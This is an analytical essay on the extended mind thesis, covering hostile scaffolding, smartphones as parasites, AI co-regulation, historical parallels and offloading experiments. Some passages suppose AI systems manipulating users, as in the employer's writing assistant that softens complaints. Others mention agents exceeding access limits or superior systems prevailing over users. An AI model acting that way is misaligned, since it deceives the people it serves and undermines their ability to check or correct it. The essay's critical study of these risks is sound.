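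Sterelny warned that external aids can be tampered with, but he thinks this is rarely a problem for widely shared resources. Altering a city's underground maps to mislead one passenger would cost a great deal. He also discusses a Monty Python sketch about a malicious Hungarian phrasebook, where the joke depends partly on how little the phrasebook's author could gain, since he can't know who will use it or where.

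Timms and Spurrett agree about maps and phrasebooks, but point out that a casino controls the whole environment and wants to influence everyone who enters. App makers need to control only what happens on a screen, and the phone sends them data on how its user responds. Chatbots weaken the protection that comes from sharing a tool in another way, because millions of people may use the same model while each reads different text. Passengers looking at the same map can notice the same mistake, but people who get different advice from a chatbot can't easily tell whether the difference reflects their circumstances or someone else's interests. Researchers can partly make up for this by sending a chatbot the same question many times with small changes, though few users would do this.

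Spurrett predicts that if a form of manipulation yields a net benefit to the manipulator, and some process of selection can find it, it will probably occur. Companies can search quickly, because they can try new versions on some of their users and pay for the failures out of existing profits. A company that automatically keeps whichever version holds people's attention longest can end up with exploitative features without anyone intending it. But laws, competition and the risk of scandal affect which forms of manipulation are profitable. Timms and Spurrett say that researchers still need to estimate how much hostile scaffolding exists, so their work establishes that the problem is real but not how common it is.

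### Smartphones as parasites

*Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), by the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, applies a similar comparison to everyday technology. In a summary republished by ScienceAlert, they define a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship with another species, the host, while harming it. Head lice, for example, live on human blood and give nothing in return. When both species benefit, as humans and their gut bacteria do, biologists call the relationship a mutualism. Either kind of relationship can evolve into the other.

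Brown and Brooks argue that people and smartphones began as mutualists, since phones helped people stay in touch, find their way and look things up. As phones became nearly indispensable, some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. The companies use data about how people scroll to hold their attention for longer. In *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from the Australian National University, Brown says that phones often thwart their users' stated goals to achieve the companies' goals.

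Brown and Brooks then ask what keeps a mutualism from turning parasitic. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by nipping the larger fish, which may chase it away or stop visiting. Biologists call this response policing, and it requires the host to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it.

Phone users struggle to do either. The companies don't advertise the features that keep people scrolling, and the experience is often pleasant. In ANU's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, a later interview, Brown says that users feel they are gaining something the whole time. A client fish feels the nip, but a phone user can lose an evening by choosing to spend a few more minutes at a time. Leaving is hard too, because people need phones for banking and government services and rely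 on them for much of their remembering and navigating. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice is not enough and favour collective measures, such as Australia's ban on social media for under-age users and restrictions on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

External parts that serve other goals create a problem for the extended mind thesis. Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting something as part of a mind include constant use and automatic trust. People who trust a device automatically don't check whether it is being used to exploit them, and people who use it constantly find it hard to give up. So the better a phone qualifies as part of its owner's mind, the less able its owner is to notice exploitation or stop using the phone.

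The comparison between phones and parasites has weaknesses. A parasite costs its host more than it gives, and phones bring large benefits, for example to people managing diabetes. Researchers disagree about how much phones cause the poor sleep and mood disorders that Brown and Brooks count among the costs. Brown and Brooks say only that the relationship is sometimes parasitic. A phone is also not a species, and companies receive the gains. The concept of hostile scaffolding describes the situation more literally because it identifies a beneficiary who shaped the device. But the parasite comparison helps explain how the relationship changes. A product can gradually become exploitative while remaining useful, and its users may have come to depend on it when it served them well.

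The title of Brown and Brooks's article suggests a choice between parts of our minds and parasites. Downes (2025), a commentator on learning and technology, reads them as proposing a third option, in which phones are symbiotic partners that partly reflect the goals of companies and can both help and harm us. Something can also be a part and a parasite at once. Timms and Spurrett mention the Medea gene in flour beetles, which in effect makes a mother's eggs poisonous and gives the antidote only to offspring that inherit the gene. If the mother has one copy and the father none, about half of her young die. The gene is as much a part of the beetle as any other gene, yet it spreads by reducing the number of her surviving young. Musk's argument that merging with AI would make people safe assumes that whatever is part of us serves our interests, and the Medea gene is a counterexample to that assumption.

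### Other people as parts of a mind

Clark and Chalmers allowed that a partner could hold some of one's beliefs, and they never required the external part to have no interests of its own. As an example, they cited a newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell rarely forgot them, and she recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies at tournaments. They said a waiter might likewise hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. They wrote that what matters is "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility".

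So an agent with its own goals can supply part of someone's mind. But only the names Nell remembered would be part of John Wooden's mind, not Nell herself. Similarly, an AI assistant's record of its user's preferences might be part of the user's mind, while its decisions about how to carry out a task would remain its own. At most, this argument shows that some of what AI does is part of us.

The three requirements also do not rule out an agent whose goals differ from the user's, just as the four conditions did not rule out Gertler's demon. Suppose the restaurant starts paying the waiter a bonus for every sea bass he sells, and he tells the regular customer that she has always loved the sea bass. As long as she trusts him, she counts as believing it, even though he made it up to earn the bonus.

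Defenders could add a requirement that the trust be deserved, which would exclude both the waiter and the demon. But whether something was part of the customer's mind would then depend on the waiter's motives, which the customer may have no way of knowing. The requirement would also be stricter for external parts than for parts of the brain. Spurrett notes that a brain subsystem that responds to its own local rewards may work against the person's overall interests, as happens in addiction, and nobody concludes that it is outside the person's mind.

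People who rely on other people have some protection besides their own judgement. An accountant knows she can lose her licence or go to prison if she cheats a client. An AI agent has no licence or liberty to lose, so any comparable pressure has to fall on the company that built it or the person who deployed it.

### Who is at the centre?

Clark answers worries about who is in charge by saying that extended thinking is centred on the organism, though not confined to it. In the passage from *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) that Spurrett quotes, he says that the human organism "spins, selects, or maintains" the supports that take part in its thinking. On this view, the organism has to put the system together and keep it going, but it doesn't have to make every decision. This differs from the test Clark rejected, which identifies the mind with whatever makes the final decision.

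Otto meets this description, since he writes in the notebook himself and carries it everywhere. A phone's owner selects the phone, but companies maintain its software and decide much of what appears on the screen. A chatbot's user does little more than choose the product and ask questions. If an AI agent chooses its own tools and starts other agents to help it, the user no longer selects all the parts. Clark's claim describes notebooks well, but it becomes less accurate as other people and machines take over assembling the system.

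Paul Smart, a researcher at the University of Southampton, considers the reverse arrangement, in which a machine is at the centre and people supply part of its processing. His *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017) calls this "human-extended machine cognition". The reCAPTCHA security service is an example. From 2007 it showed website visitors words that software had failed to read in scanned books and newspapers, and it used their answers to complete the digital text. Visitors thought they were only proving that they were human, but they served the software as a reading module that was always available and easy to consult. The software compared several visitors' answers instead of accepting each one automatically, which is more checking than Otto does.

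The software had no goal of its own in this case, because engineers had decided what to digitise. A part can therefore be at the centre of a system without benefiting from it. But the example shows that the parity principle works in both directions. If a step counts as the machine's processing when a chip does it, it also counts when a person does it. Anyone who uses parity to show that machines are part of us has to accept that we can be part of machines. Humans and AI form one system in both arrangements, so we can't tell from that fact alone which one we are in.

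The difference matters when a better component appears. Otto can replace his notebook with a phone and carry on with his life. Once software could read distorted words well, reCAPTCHA no longer needed people to read them. A merger with a machine at its centre would include people only while they were useful to it, unless somebody designed it to keep them.

### The case for AI as part of the self

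Others think close involvement with AI is a reason to stop treating it as separate from people. In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, can't succeed by constraining an external system. They want researchers to model AI as part of the self and to seek alignment in the combined system of human and machine.

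Their main reason is that AI already influences what people notice and how they frame their choices. They draw on Chiriatti and colleagues' idea of System 0. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. System 0 is the filtering and sorting that AI does before either begins, as when a recommendation system chooses which few articles out of thousands a reader will see. A supervisor who gets her information through the AI she supervises doesn't have an independent view of that AI. Gutoreva and colleagues conclude that misalignment is a property of the human and the AI together. Their remedy is "cognitive co-regulation", in which each continually constrains and adapts to the other.

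Gutoreva and colleagues give humans and AI different roles. Humans set the goals, interpret the context and make value judgements, while AI recognises patterns, combines information and explores alternatives. A search engine returns a list of sources to compare, whereas a chatbot searches, selects and summarises in a single answer. Gutoreva and colleagues worry that people may then feel they understand a subject while losing the ability to check what they have read. They therefore want AI systems to show sources, communicate uncertainty, help users compare sources and prompt them to verify important claims.

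Gambling machines support this diagnosis. Telling a player to pay more attention to the odds would do little good, because the machine produces the evidence she attends to. Studying the player and the machine together reveals the fault sooner than studying either one alone.

An AI that pursues different goals from its user's may still be part of the self. People have conflicting desires, and a smoker who wants both to quit and to have a cigarette is still one person. Conflicting goals are a bigger problem for the claim that co-regulation can replace control. Gutoreva and colleagues' arrangement requires humans to keep setting the goals and each side to be able to constrain the other. If an AI pursued a different goal and was better than its user at planning and persuasion, it would constrain the user far more than the user could constrain it. To restore mutual constraint, someone would have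 to be able to correct or stop the AI, which is the kind of control that co-regulation was meant to replace.

Gutoreva and colleagues reply to defenders of ordinary supervision that agents working over many steps can disrupt it before the supervisor can recover, and they present this as a reason to adopt co-regulation. But they concede that they developed their claims mainly with conversational systems in mind, and that the claims may not carry over to agents working over long periods. So their proposal is least certain to apply to agents, even though agents are an important reason for it. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet directly validated their framework or empirically tested System 0.

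One proposed measure of the closeness of a human and an AI is the mutual information between their decisions, which is the amount that knowing one side's decisions reduces uncertainty about the other's. This measure can't show who is leading. Suppose the two make a series of yes-or-no decisions, half of them yes, and always agree. The mutual information is 1 bit per decision, the highest possible value, whether the AI copies the user or the user copies the AI. It is also 1 bit if they always disagree, because each decision still reveals the other. Another proposed measure is how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. The departure would be small for a user who simply copies, but also for one whose AI has learned to predict her well. To tell these users apart, researchers would have to record what each thought before she saw the suggestion.

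Sometimes a writer may not have a definite thought yet when software suggests how to continue. The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo argue that generative AI can take part in forming a person's intentions while she is creating something. They call this "midtended" cognition because it falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside tools. For example, a writer who has typed half a sentence may accept the software's ending and find that it says what she meant, though she might have meant something else without the suggestion.

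Divergence doesn't refute this account either, but it does make the account worrying. People usually judge whether an AI system serves its user by comparing what it did with what the user intended. If the system helped form the intention, the two may match even when the system favours somebody else's interests. Suppose an employer's writing assistant suggests softer wording whenever an employee drafts a complaint. The employee might sincerely endorse every sentence of the mild letter she sends. Neither she nor the assistant would detect any conflict, and the employer would have avoided a serious complaint.

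### Five questions about an external part

Timms and Spurrett ask who benefits, Brown and Brooks ask whether users can police their devices, and Clark looks for the organism that holds the system together. The five questions in the table below combine these concerns but do not come from any published test. The answers are judgements about typical cases.

| External part | Who sets the goal? | Can the user check it? | Does it stop when the user stops? | Can the user replace it? | Who prevails in a conflict? |
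|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | The user | Yes, by reading it | Yes | Yes, by copying the entries | The user |
| Smartphone | The user, app makers and advertisers | Partly, because the user can't see why apps show what they show | No, because apps can keep collecting data and sending alerts | The device easily, the accounts and services less so | The user can switch it off, but often loses the contest for attention |
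| Chatbot with memory | The user asks, within limits and habits set by the developer | Partly, by comparing its claims with other sources | Mostly, since it usually waits for a question | Yes, but a new one may lack the saved notes | The user, if she notices the conflict |
| Delegated agent | The user sets the overall task, and the agent chooses the steps | Often only afterwards, from records of what it did | No, it can continue until it finishes or someone stops it | Usually, though changing in the middle of a task is harder | The user, if she notices in time and can withdraw its access |
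| System that outperforms its user everywhere | Its owner or developer, or the system itself | Not by her own judgement | Not necessarily | Only if she can manage without it and its controllers allow it | The system or whoever controls it, unless its design makes it give way |

The smartphone differs from the notebook on every question, so Otto is a poor guide even to devices that most people own. But the answers don't all get worse from one row to the next, since a chatbot that waits for questions stops more reliably than a phone full of apps. Three years of saved notes strengthen the case that a chatbot is part of its user's mind, but they also make it harder for her to replace the chatbot if the company changes how it behaves.

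Being unable to check something doesn't mean that it is exploiting you. Most patients can't judge whether a surgeon is operating correctly, but they are usually right to trust surgeons because other surgeons can judge, hospitals keep records, and patients can sue. Someone who relied on a system that was better than her at everything would need other experts, independent tests or other AI systems to protect her in a similar way. These would help only if the checkers could keep up with the system and did not share its interests.

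With a delegated agent, the timing of checks also matters. An agent can take many steps while its user is asleep, including sending messages or deleting files. Users keep more control if they limit the agent's access beforehand, although agents have sometimes exceeded such limits.

No existing system outperforms people at everything, so the last row is a projection. Systems can already outperform people at a single task, such as chess, but losing at chess harms nobody because the player can leave. The last row is dangerous because it combines superior ability with goals that the user doesn't set and a reliance that she can't end. A more capable system could still give way in a conflict if its developers had succeeded in making it accept correction, a property that researchers call corrigibility. Its user would then be safe because it accepted correction, whether or not it was part of her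 mind.

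## The historical record: writing, calculators and smartphones

People handed mental work to outside aids long before phones and chatbots. Critics warned that several of these aids would weaken the mind, but people went on to achieve more with them than without them. Clark bases an argument on this history, and people who are calm about AI often rely on a simpler version of that argument, that humans will absorb AI because they absorbed writing, calculators and smartphones.

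### Clark's argument from history

Clark (2000), in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, an essay that preceded his 2003 book, describes the brain as an engine for completing patterns, as when someone hears the first bars of a song and recalls the rest. He calls such an engine "Good at Frisbee, Bad at Logic", yet people plan holidays and run economies. Clark, crediting David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and other neural network researchers, explains that people use outside symbols to break long problems into short ones. To multiply 667 by 999 on paper, a person multiplies 9 by 7, writes down the 3, carries the 6 and moves to the next digit. Each step is a pattern she learned by heart, and the paper holds the intermediate results.

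Writing an article works in a similar way. The writer reads old notes, scribbles reactions in the margins, rearranges them and reads them again. Her brain supplies fragments, and she uses the page to build them into an argument.

Clark lists the tools that made this possible, from speech and counting through written text and numerals to printing and digital media. He calls them "mindware upgrades" because he thinks each one changed how human minds work, as well as how much information people could store. He suggests this is possible because human brains stay unusually plastic through a long childhood and so develop around whatever tools their culture has. But he presents this as one possible story and calls the question of what set humans apart "largely unresolved".

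Clark's 2003 book applies the argument to predictions of a post-human future. In a passage quoted in First Things' review, *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, he calls that future a "dangerous and mistaken image". Even the deepest mergers with technology, he writes, would reflect "their thoroughly human source".

Another reviewer, the philosopher Neil Levy (2003), accepted that people have been cyborgs in the cognitively extended sense since they learned to speak. But he read Clark as concluding that people therefore have nothing to fear from new technologies, and called that a non sequitur. Even if using tools is harmless in itself, people still have to judge each new tool on its merits.

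Clark's later work on AI comes closer to Levy's position. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he again describes building hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature, and says this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) explains as a set of critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading a person's own. On this view, people should be as careful about which mental work they give to AI as they are about what they let into their own minds.

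This advice is hard to combine with Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic trust, because a user with good habits checks what the AI tells her. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Clark could reply that people can take care when they choose a tool and trust it afterwards, as they do with a dictionary. But a dictionary's entries stay the same, while a chatbot composes a new answer each time and its maker can replace the underlying model overnight. A careful choice last year is therefore weak evidence that today's answers are reliable.

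### Writing

The oldest famous warning survives because Plato wrote it down in the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offered King Thamus the gift of writing. As Levy retells the story, the king refused because people would stop using their memories and mistake the appearance of knowledge for its substance.

Thamus was partly right, since oral poets could perform epics from memory and few people in literate societies can. People came to rely on writing to preserve exact wording, but they still had to decide what to write, understand it and judge whether it was true, because a scroll does none of these things.

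Writing also changed the brains of people who learned to read. Reading is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for it. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* describes the neural recycling hypothesis, which holds that learning to read takes over brain areas that otherwise deal with faces and objects. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* summarises a study in which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues used fMRI brain scans to compare literate and illiterate people. In people who could read, written sentences activated the whole left-hemisphere language network, and a region on the left side of the brain responded to script. That region responded less to faces and checkerboards, which led Dehaene's team to speculate that literacy might make people worse at perceiving faces.

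Behavioural tests suggest that, in exchange, readers get better at ignoring irrelevant parts of a picture. In the face composite task, researchers join the top half of one face to the bottom half of another and ask people to judge one half while ignoring the other. People who can't help seeing the face as a whole do worse. *Let's face it* reports that literate people were better at ignoring the irrelevant part than people who had never learned to read, with pictures of houses as well as faces. Other tests seem to conflict with this, perhaps because they used different tasks and pictures, so it is still unsettled whether reading makes people worse at recognising faces.

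People who learn to read usually also go to school, so the effects of the two are easier to separate in adults who missed ordinary schooling and learned to read late. One MRI study found more grey matter in several brain regions in such adults than in people who still couldn't read. But *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* points out that a thicker cortex doesn't have to contain more neurons. It also reports its own counts of neurons, made after death, in part of the temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus, an area important for memory. Men with at least eight years of school had no more neurons there than men with four years or fewer. These findings fit Clark's picture of a brain that adapts to its tools, though they suggest it does so mostly by putting existing tissue to new uses.

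A book stores the words, but the reader supplies the ability to read them and keeps that ability when she closes the book. Someone who asks a chatbot to read a report and tell her the conclusion hands over the reading as well.

### Calculators

Calculators took over the steps of a calculation, but the person still decided which numbers to enter and which operation to use, and could notice when an answer looked absurd. Many teachers and parents feared that children who used calculators would never learn arithmetic, and researchers tested this in classrooms.

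*Calculator Use*, a research brief from NCTM, the main association of mathematics teachers in the United States, draws on nearly 200 studies. It concludes that calculators did not harm pupils' skills, and that they improved understanding of mathematical concepts and attitudes towards the subject. NCTM was not neutral, having long recommended calculators in class, but independent reviewers had reached similar conclusions. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) statistically combined the results of 53 studies. The version she later published found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were integral to both teaching and testing.

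A test that allows calculators measures what a pupil and a calculator can do together, which is the right measure if calculators will always be available, but it reveals little about the pupil alone. A reviewer in the late 1970s also made the reassuring result conditional on pupils learning the basics first. Many of the early studies that tested pupils without calculators measured pencil-and-paper methods, so they are weaker evidence about mental arithmetic. Clark himself accepts that something can be lost. In a passage that First Things quotes, he says people may come to rely on pen and paper so deeply that the brain alone can't do larger sums.

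In the trials, calculators did little harm in classrooms where a teacher chose when to introduce them and kept teaching the subject they could have replaced. This is good evidence that people can adapt to such a tool, but it is limited to cases where someone organised the adaptation.

### Smartphones

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that police generally may not search an arrested person's phone without a warrant, though they may search the person's pockets (SCOTUSblog, *Riley v. California*). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phones were now so much a part of daily life that a visitor from Mars might take them for "an important feature of human anatomy" (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Riley v. California*, 2014). He added that the kind of smartphone the police took from Riley had been unheard of ten years earlier, and that most American adults now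 owned one.

This remark, which supporters of the cyborg claim like, was a joke by Roberts about how common phones are. The Court protected phones because of the private information they hold. It did not rule that a phone is part of its owner, and police can still search one with a warrant.

Another passage of the opinion is more relevant to AI. The government had argued that searching a phone was no different from searching other things people carry. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) reported, Roberts compared this to saying that a horse ride and a flight to the moon are alike because both "are ways of getting from point A to point B". He looked instead at how much a phone stores and how many functions it has. Arguing that AI agents are like notebooks because both help people think is the kind of argument the Court rejected.

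Smartphones took over remembering telephone numbers and appointments, finding routes and much of the work of looking things up. Their owners still decided whom to call and where to go. But they gave up some control over their attention, which readers and calculator users had kept, because apps now choose much of what people see next and alert them without being asked. Some philosophers compare phones to parasites for this reason. The smartphone is therefore a poor example of a tool that people absorbed without trouble, and it is the closest of the three to AI.

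### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that alarm has followed every powerful cognitive technology, that writing extended memory instead of weakening it, and that this record should make people less confident in the latest alarm. But it admits that the historical comparison has limits, describing agentic AI as the first technology to replace human inference, whereas earlier ones stored or transmitted what people had inferred.

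Calculators also replaced a kind of inference. Before electronic machines, observatories and laboratories employed people called computers to do long calculations by hand, and machines eventually took over the whole job. Society could tolerate this replacement partly because the machines could only calculate, which left the people who had done the sums with plenty of other work, including programming the machines.

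A better way to draw the line is by the kind of work people hand over. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts the comparison with calculators for fixed procedures and looking things up, where delegation is often sensible. It rejects the comparison for integrative reasoning, which includes combining evidence and building and evaluating arguments. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that earlier technologies shifted mental work but left people responsible for interpreting and checking the results, whereas generative AI can explain, compare alternatives and recommend what to do. *Doom Researching* gives examples from academic work. A researcher who has AI find a reference still makes her own judgements. If it summarises the literature for her, it replaces some of her reading and synthesis, and if it decides which questions matter, little of the judgement is hers.

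In 2003 Levy argued that looking up a definition isn't the same as knowing a word, because knowing a word is the skill of using it well. He thought tools could supply facts but couldn't replace skills like this one. Language models now use unusual words appropriately in sentences nobody has written before. Whether or not they understand those words, they can do at least some of what Levy thought would stay with people.

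Clark (2024) pointed to another gap in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*. Chatbots learned from descriptions of what people do, but couldn't intervene in the world and learn from the result. He compared them to someone who has a library of past experiments but can't run any. AI agents that test and correct their own work have begun to fill that gap, though learning during one task is different from lasting changes to the model. Clark also thought chatbots lacked a drive to survive, a shared culture and a view of themselves as having beliefs. He saw nothing pushing AI systems towards these at the time, but thought none was "obviously off-limits".

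In his 2000 essay, Clark welcomed tools that adapt to their users and expected them to become part of a person, as the hippocampus is. But unlike a hippocampus, which adapts to one person and dies with her, an AI system can adapt to millions of people while its developer adjusts it to increase the company's revenue. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's work on "AI extenders" as a better framework. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect adaptive and capable tools to bring their own risks. The skill that the tool extends may weaken, the user may become dependent, and someone may manipulate her through the tool.

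Few tools in the historical record act without being asked, and those that do have narrow aims that people chose for them. An alarm clock, for example, rings at the hour its owner set. A sheepdog is a better precedent for AI, since it has its own desires and makes decisions out of the shepherd's sight. But people bred dogs for cooperation over thousands of years, and dogs don't plan better than their owners.

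### States, armies and companies

Institutions are the strongest precedents for outside systems with their own goals. Thomas Hobbes described the state in *Leviathan* (1651) as "an artificial man", with the sovereign as its soul and the magistrates as its joints. Many institutions have goals in the same sense as AI agents. Over fifty years, a company can replace every employee and still pursue profit. Institutions also do things no individual can, such as building an airliner.

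A company's goals can grow beyond what its founders wanted. London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices. Two centuries later it governed much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men. It kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1770, when a large part of the population died. Parliament began to regulate the company seriously in 1773, and the British Crown took over its territories in 1858 after a major rebellion.

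An institution can also constrain the person formally in charge. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II hoped France would stay out of the war and wanted to send the German army east, against Russia alone. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The army had a plan for attacking in the west, and when the hope of French neutrality collapsed that evening, the plan went ahead.

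These cases give the continuity claim some support. People have long lived inside systems that are more powerful than they are and that pursue aims no single member chose, and they often call those systems "we". Someone who thinks a world with powerful artificial agents would be entirely new has to explain why the East India Company wasn't one.

Institutions are a much weaker reason for calm. The East India Company was staffed and directed by people with mostly human motives, and it still did terrible harm to people it had no reason to care about. If institutions are the model for AI, the lesson is that systems with their own goals need laws, courts, elections and sometimes rebellions to restrain them. Britain took more than 250 years to bring the company fully under government control.

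Institutions also depend on their members in a way that AI may not. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Workers strike, officials leak documents and clerks quietly ignore instructions. Rulers have to allow for this, which limits what an institution can do even when its leaders are ruthless. A state that replaced its soldiers and clerks with obedient AI agents would still be an institution, but it would be more dangerous because it would no longer have that limit.

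People did eventually learn to live with states and companies, and citizens of well-run democracies are better off with them than without them. This is the best historical reason for optimism about AI. But the parliaments and courts that restrained companies were also made of people, worked at about the same speed as the companies, and understood them reasonably well. The precedent would apply to AI only if the institutions responsible for restraining AI could keep up with it.

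### What surviving societies can't show

The history of tools is biased because the people who came through each change tell the story. Readers wrote nearly everything we know about the arrival of reading, and they judged it by their own standards. An oral poet might have judged the loss of trained memory more harshly. A list of tools that humanity successfully absorbed leaves out such losses. It also leaves out the loss of the ability to read khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inca empire kept records. Specialists could read them, but this knowledge largely disappeared after the Spanish conquest, and scholars today can interpret many of the numbers but can't read the cords fully.

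The historical record also can't include a technology that wiped out humanity, because no one would be left to record it. This means that even a long history of adapting to new technologies will contain no example of the outcome that people most fear from AI succession. Past survival is still evidence that humans can adapt, since a species that handled new tools badly would probably have suffered disasters more often, but it is weaker evidence than the unbroken record suggests.

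Even without this bias, a few good outcomes don't justify much confidence. With no other information, Laplace's rule of succession, a probability formula unrelated to AI succession, estimates the chance that the next case will go well as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* good outcomes in *n* cases. Five out of five give 6/7, or about 86%, and twenty out of twenty give 21/22, or about 95%. A 5% chance of failure is acceptable for a new kind of calculator, which schools can stop using, but alarmingly high for a transfer of control that people might be unable to reverse.

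The formula also applies only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. The record is encouraging if AI is like notebooks and calculators but much worse if it is like empires and trading companies, and counting past successes can't determine which comparison is right.

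## Controlled experiments: taking away the machine, then the person

Clark and Chalmers proposed testing whether an outside object belongs to a thinking system by checking whether removing it lowers performance as losing part of the brain would. Experimenters can do this by taking a device away from people who have been using it. They can also remove the person and see how well the machine does alone.

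People may do worse without a device for at least three reasons. They may have integrated it into their own reasoning, so that the person and the device each affect what the other does next. They may merely depend on it for a task they can't or won't do themselves. Or their own ability may have declined, so that they now do worse than similar people who never had the device. Only a comparison with such people can reveal a loss of skill. The difficulty people have without their phones is consistent with all three explanations.

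### Memory for what a computer has saved

The best-known experiments on this subject are the four in *Google Effects on Memory*, which the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. In one, about 60 undergraduates typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them. In another, the computer filed each statement in a named folder, and people remembered the folders better than the statements.

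Sparrow and her colleagues compared this to the way couples and coworkers divide up what they need to remember, as when John Wooden relied on his wife Nell to remember names. On that reading, the students, who still remembered where to look, had adapted sensibly to a reliable store of information.

The experiment that drew the most scrutiny tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or difficult trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. After difficult questions they were slower with words such as "Google", as if the word's meaning had distracted them. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in a 2018 project that retested 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. They found no significant effect in 104 people, or in 234 after recruiting more. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in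 a public record of replications, gives the p-values as 0.26 and 0.45. Differences at least as large as those observed would occur 26% and 45% of the time if there were no effect.

Sparrow objected that the replication had shown each word too often and had kept computer terms from 2006, by then obsolete. She also said that participants should have memorised a six-digit number before every word instead of once per block. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, revised the experiment to meet these complaints. He tested 117 people in Germany and analysed the data from 89. After difficult questions, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 for ordinary ones. His data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

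Neither replication repeated the experiment with saved and erased statements. Schooler and Storm did so in a 2021 paper in *Memory*, and concluded that people remember saved information less well than erased information if they think the saving process is reliable. So forgetting seems to depend on trust, which is also one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind.

Other studies support the idea that people remember less of what they leave outside their heads. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), people copied patterns on a screen and could look back at the original as they worked. Looking back more made them faster, but they remembered less of what they had copied. In one experiment, people who were not expecting a memory test remembered more when they could choose how often to look back than when they had to rely on the screen as much as possible. KQED's *Recent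 studies on the Google effect* describes another 2021 study, in which people who searched the web for information learned less than people who read it on a screen, even though the searchers had found the right material.

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled earlier studies and found that people who already know a lot are less susceptible to these effects. People don't always judge well when to rely on a device. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) summarises research in which people set more external reminders than they needed, and those previously allowed to use reminders went on using them more.

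This is the most favourable evidence for integration, since people seem to adjust what they remember to what a trusted device stores for them. The students remembered less about the statements they thought were safely stored, but nobody tested whether their general memory had got worse. The tasks were also brief, and the computers only stored what people had typed.

### Pupils who lost their AI tutor

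A chatbot can also do the exercise that would have taught someone to manage without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

The pupils were reviewing mathematics they had already covered in class. In the first part of each study session, they all solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One randomly chosen group had no other help. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat interface built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions, written with input from teachers, to help pupils without simply giving them the answers. In the second part, every pupil took an exam without any aids.

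On the practice problems, the GPT Base group did 48% better than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group did 127% better. On the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the group that had practiced without AI, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as that group.

Bastani and colleagues found from conversation records that pupils often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them. These pupils did not think they had learned less or would do worse on the exam, so they had no reason to change how they used the tool.

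Pupils in the GPT Base group missed some of the practice that the others got, so part of the skill never formed. On the reading of the extended mind that credits beliefs and abilities to the larger system, the pupil and GPT-4 together were good at the practice problems, but most of the ability stayed with GPT-4 when the experimenters separated them. This held even for GPT Tutor, whose users more than doubled their practice scores but got no advantage in the exam.

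The results come from one school, one subject and a model that developers have long since surpassed, and the exam followed directly after the practice. AI help doesn't always have this effect. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints while they worked on algebra or statistics. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than people without hints, although the two hint groups did not differ significantly. Hints leave learners much more of the work than finished solutions do. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, raises the same worry about schoolwork more widely, though the paper has not yet passed peer review.

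Skilled adults can get worse too. Shaw and Nave, whose experiments appear below, cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI to help look for growths in the bowel, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. These doctors could already do the task, so this looks like a loss of skill. But the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the difference.

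### Essays written with ChatGPT

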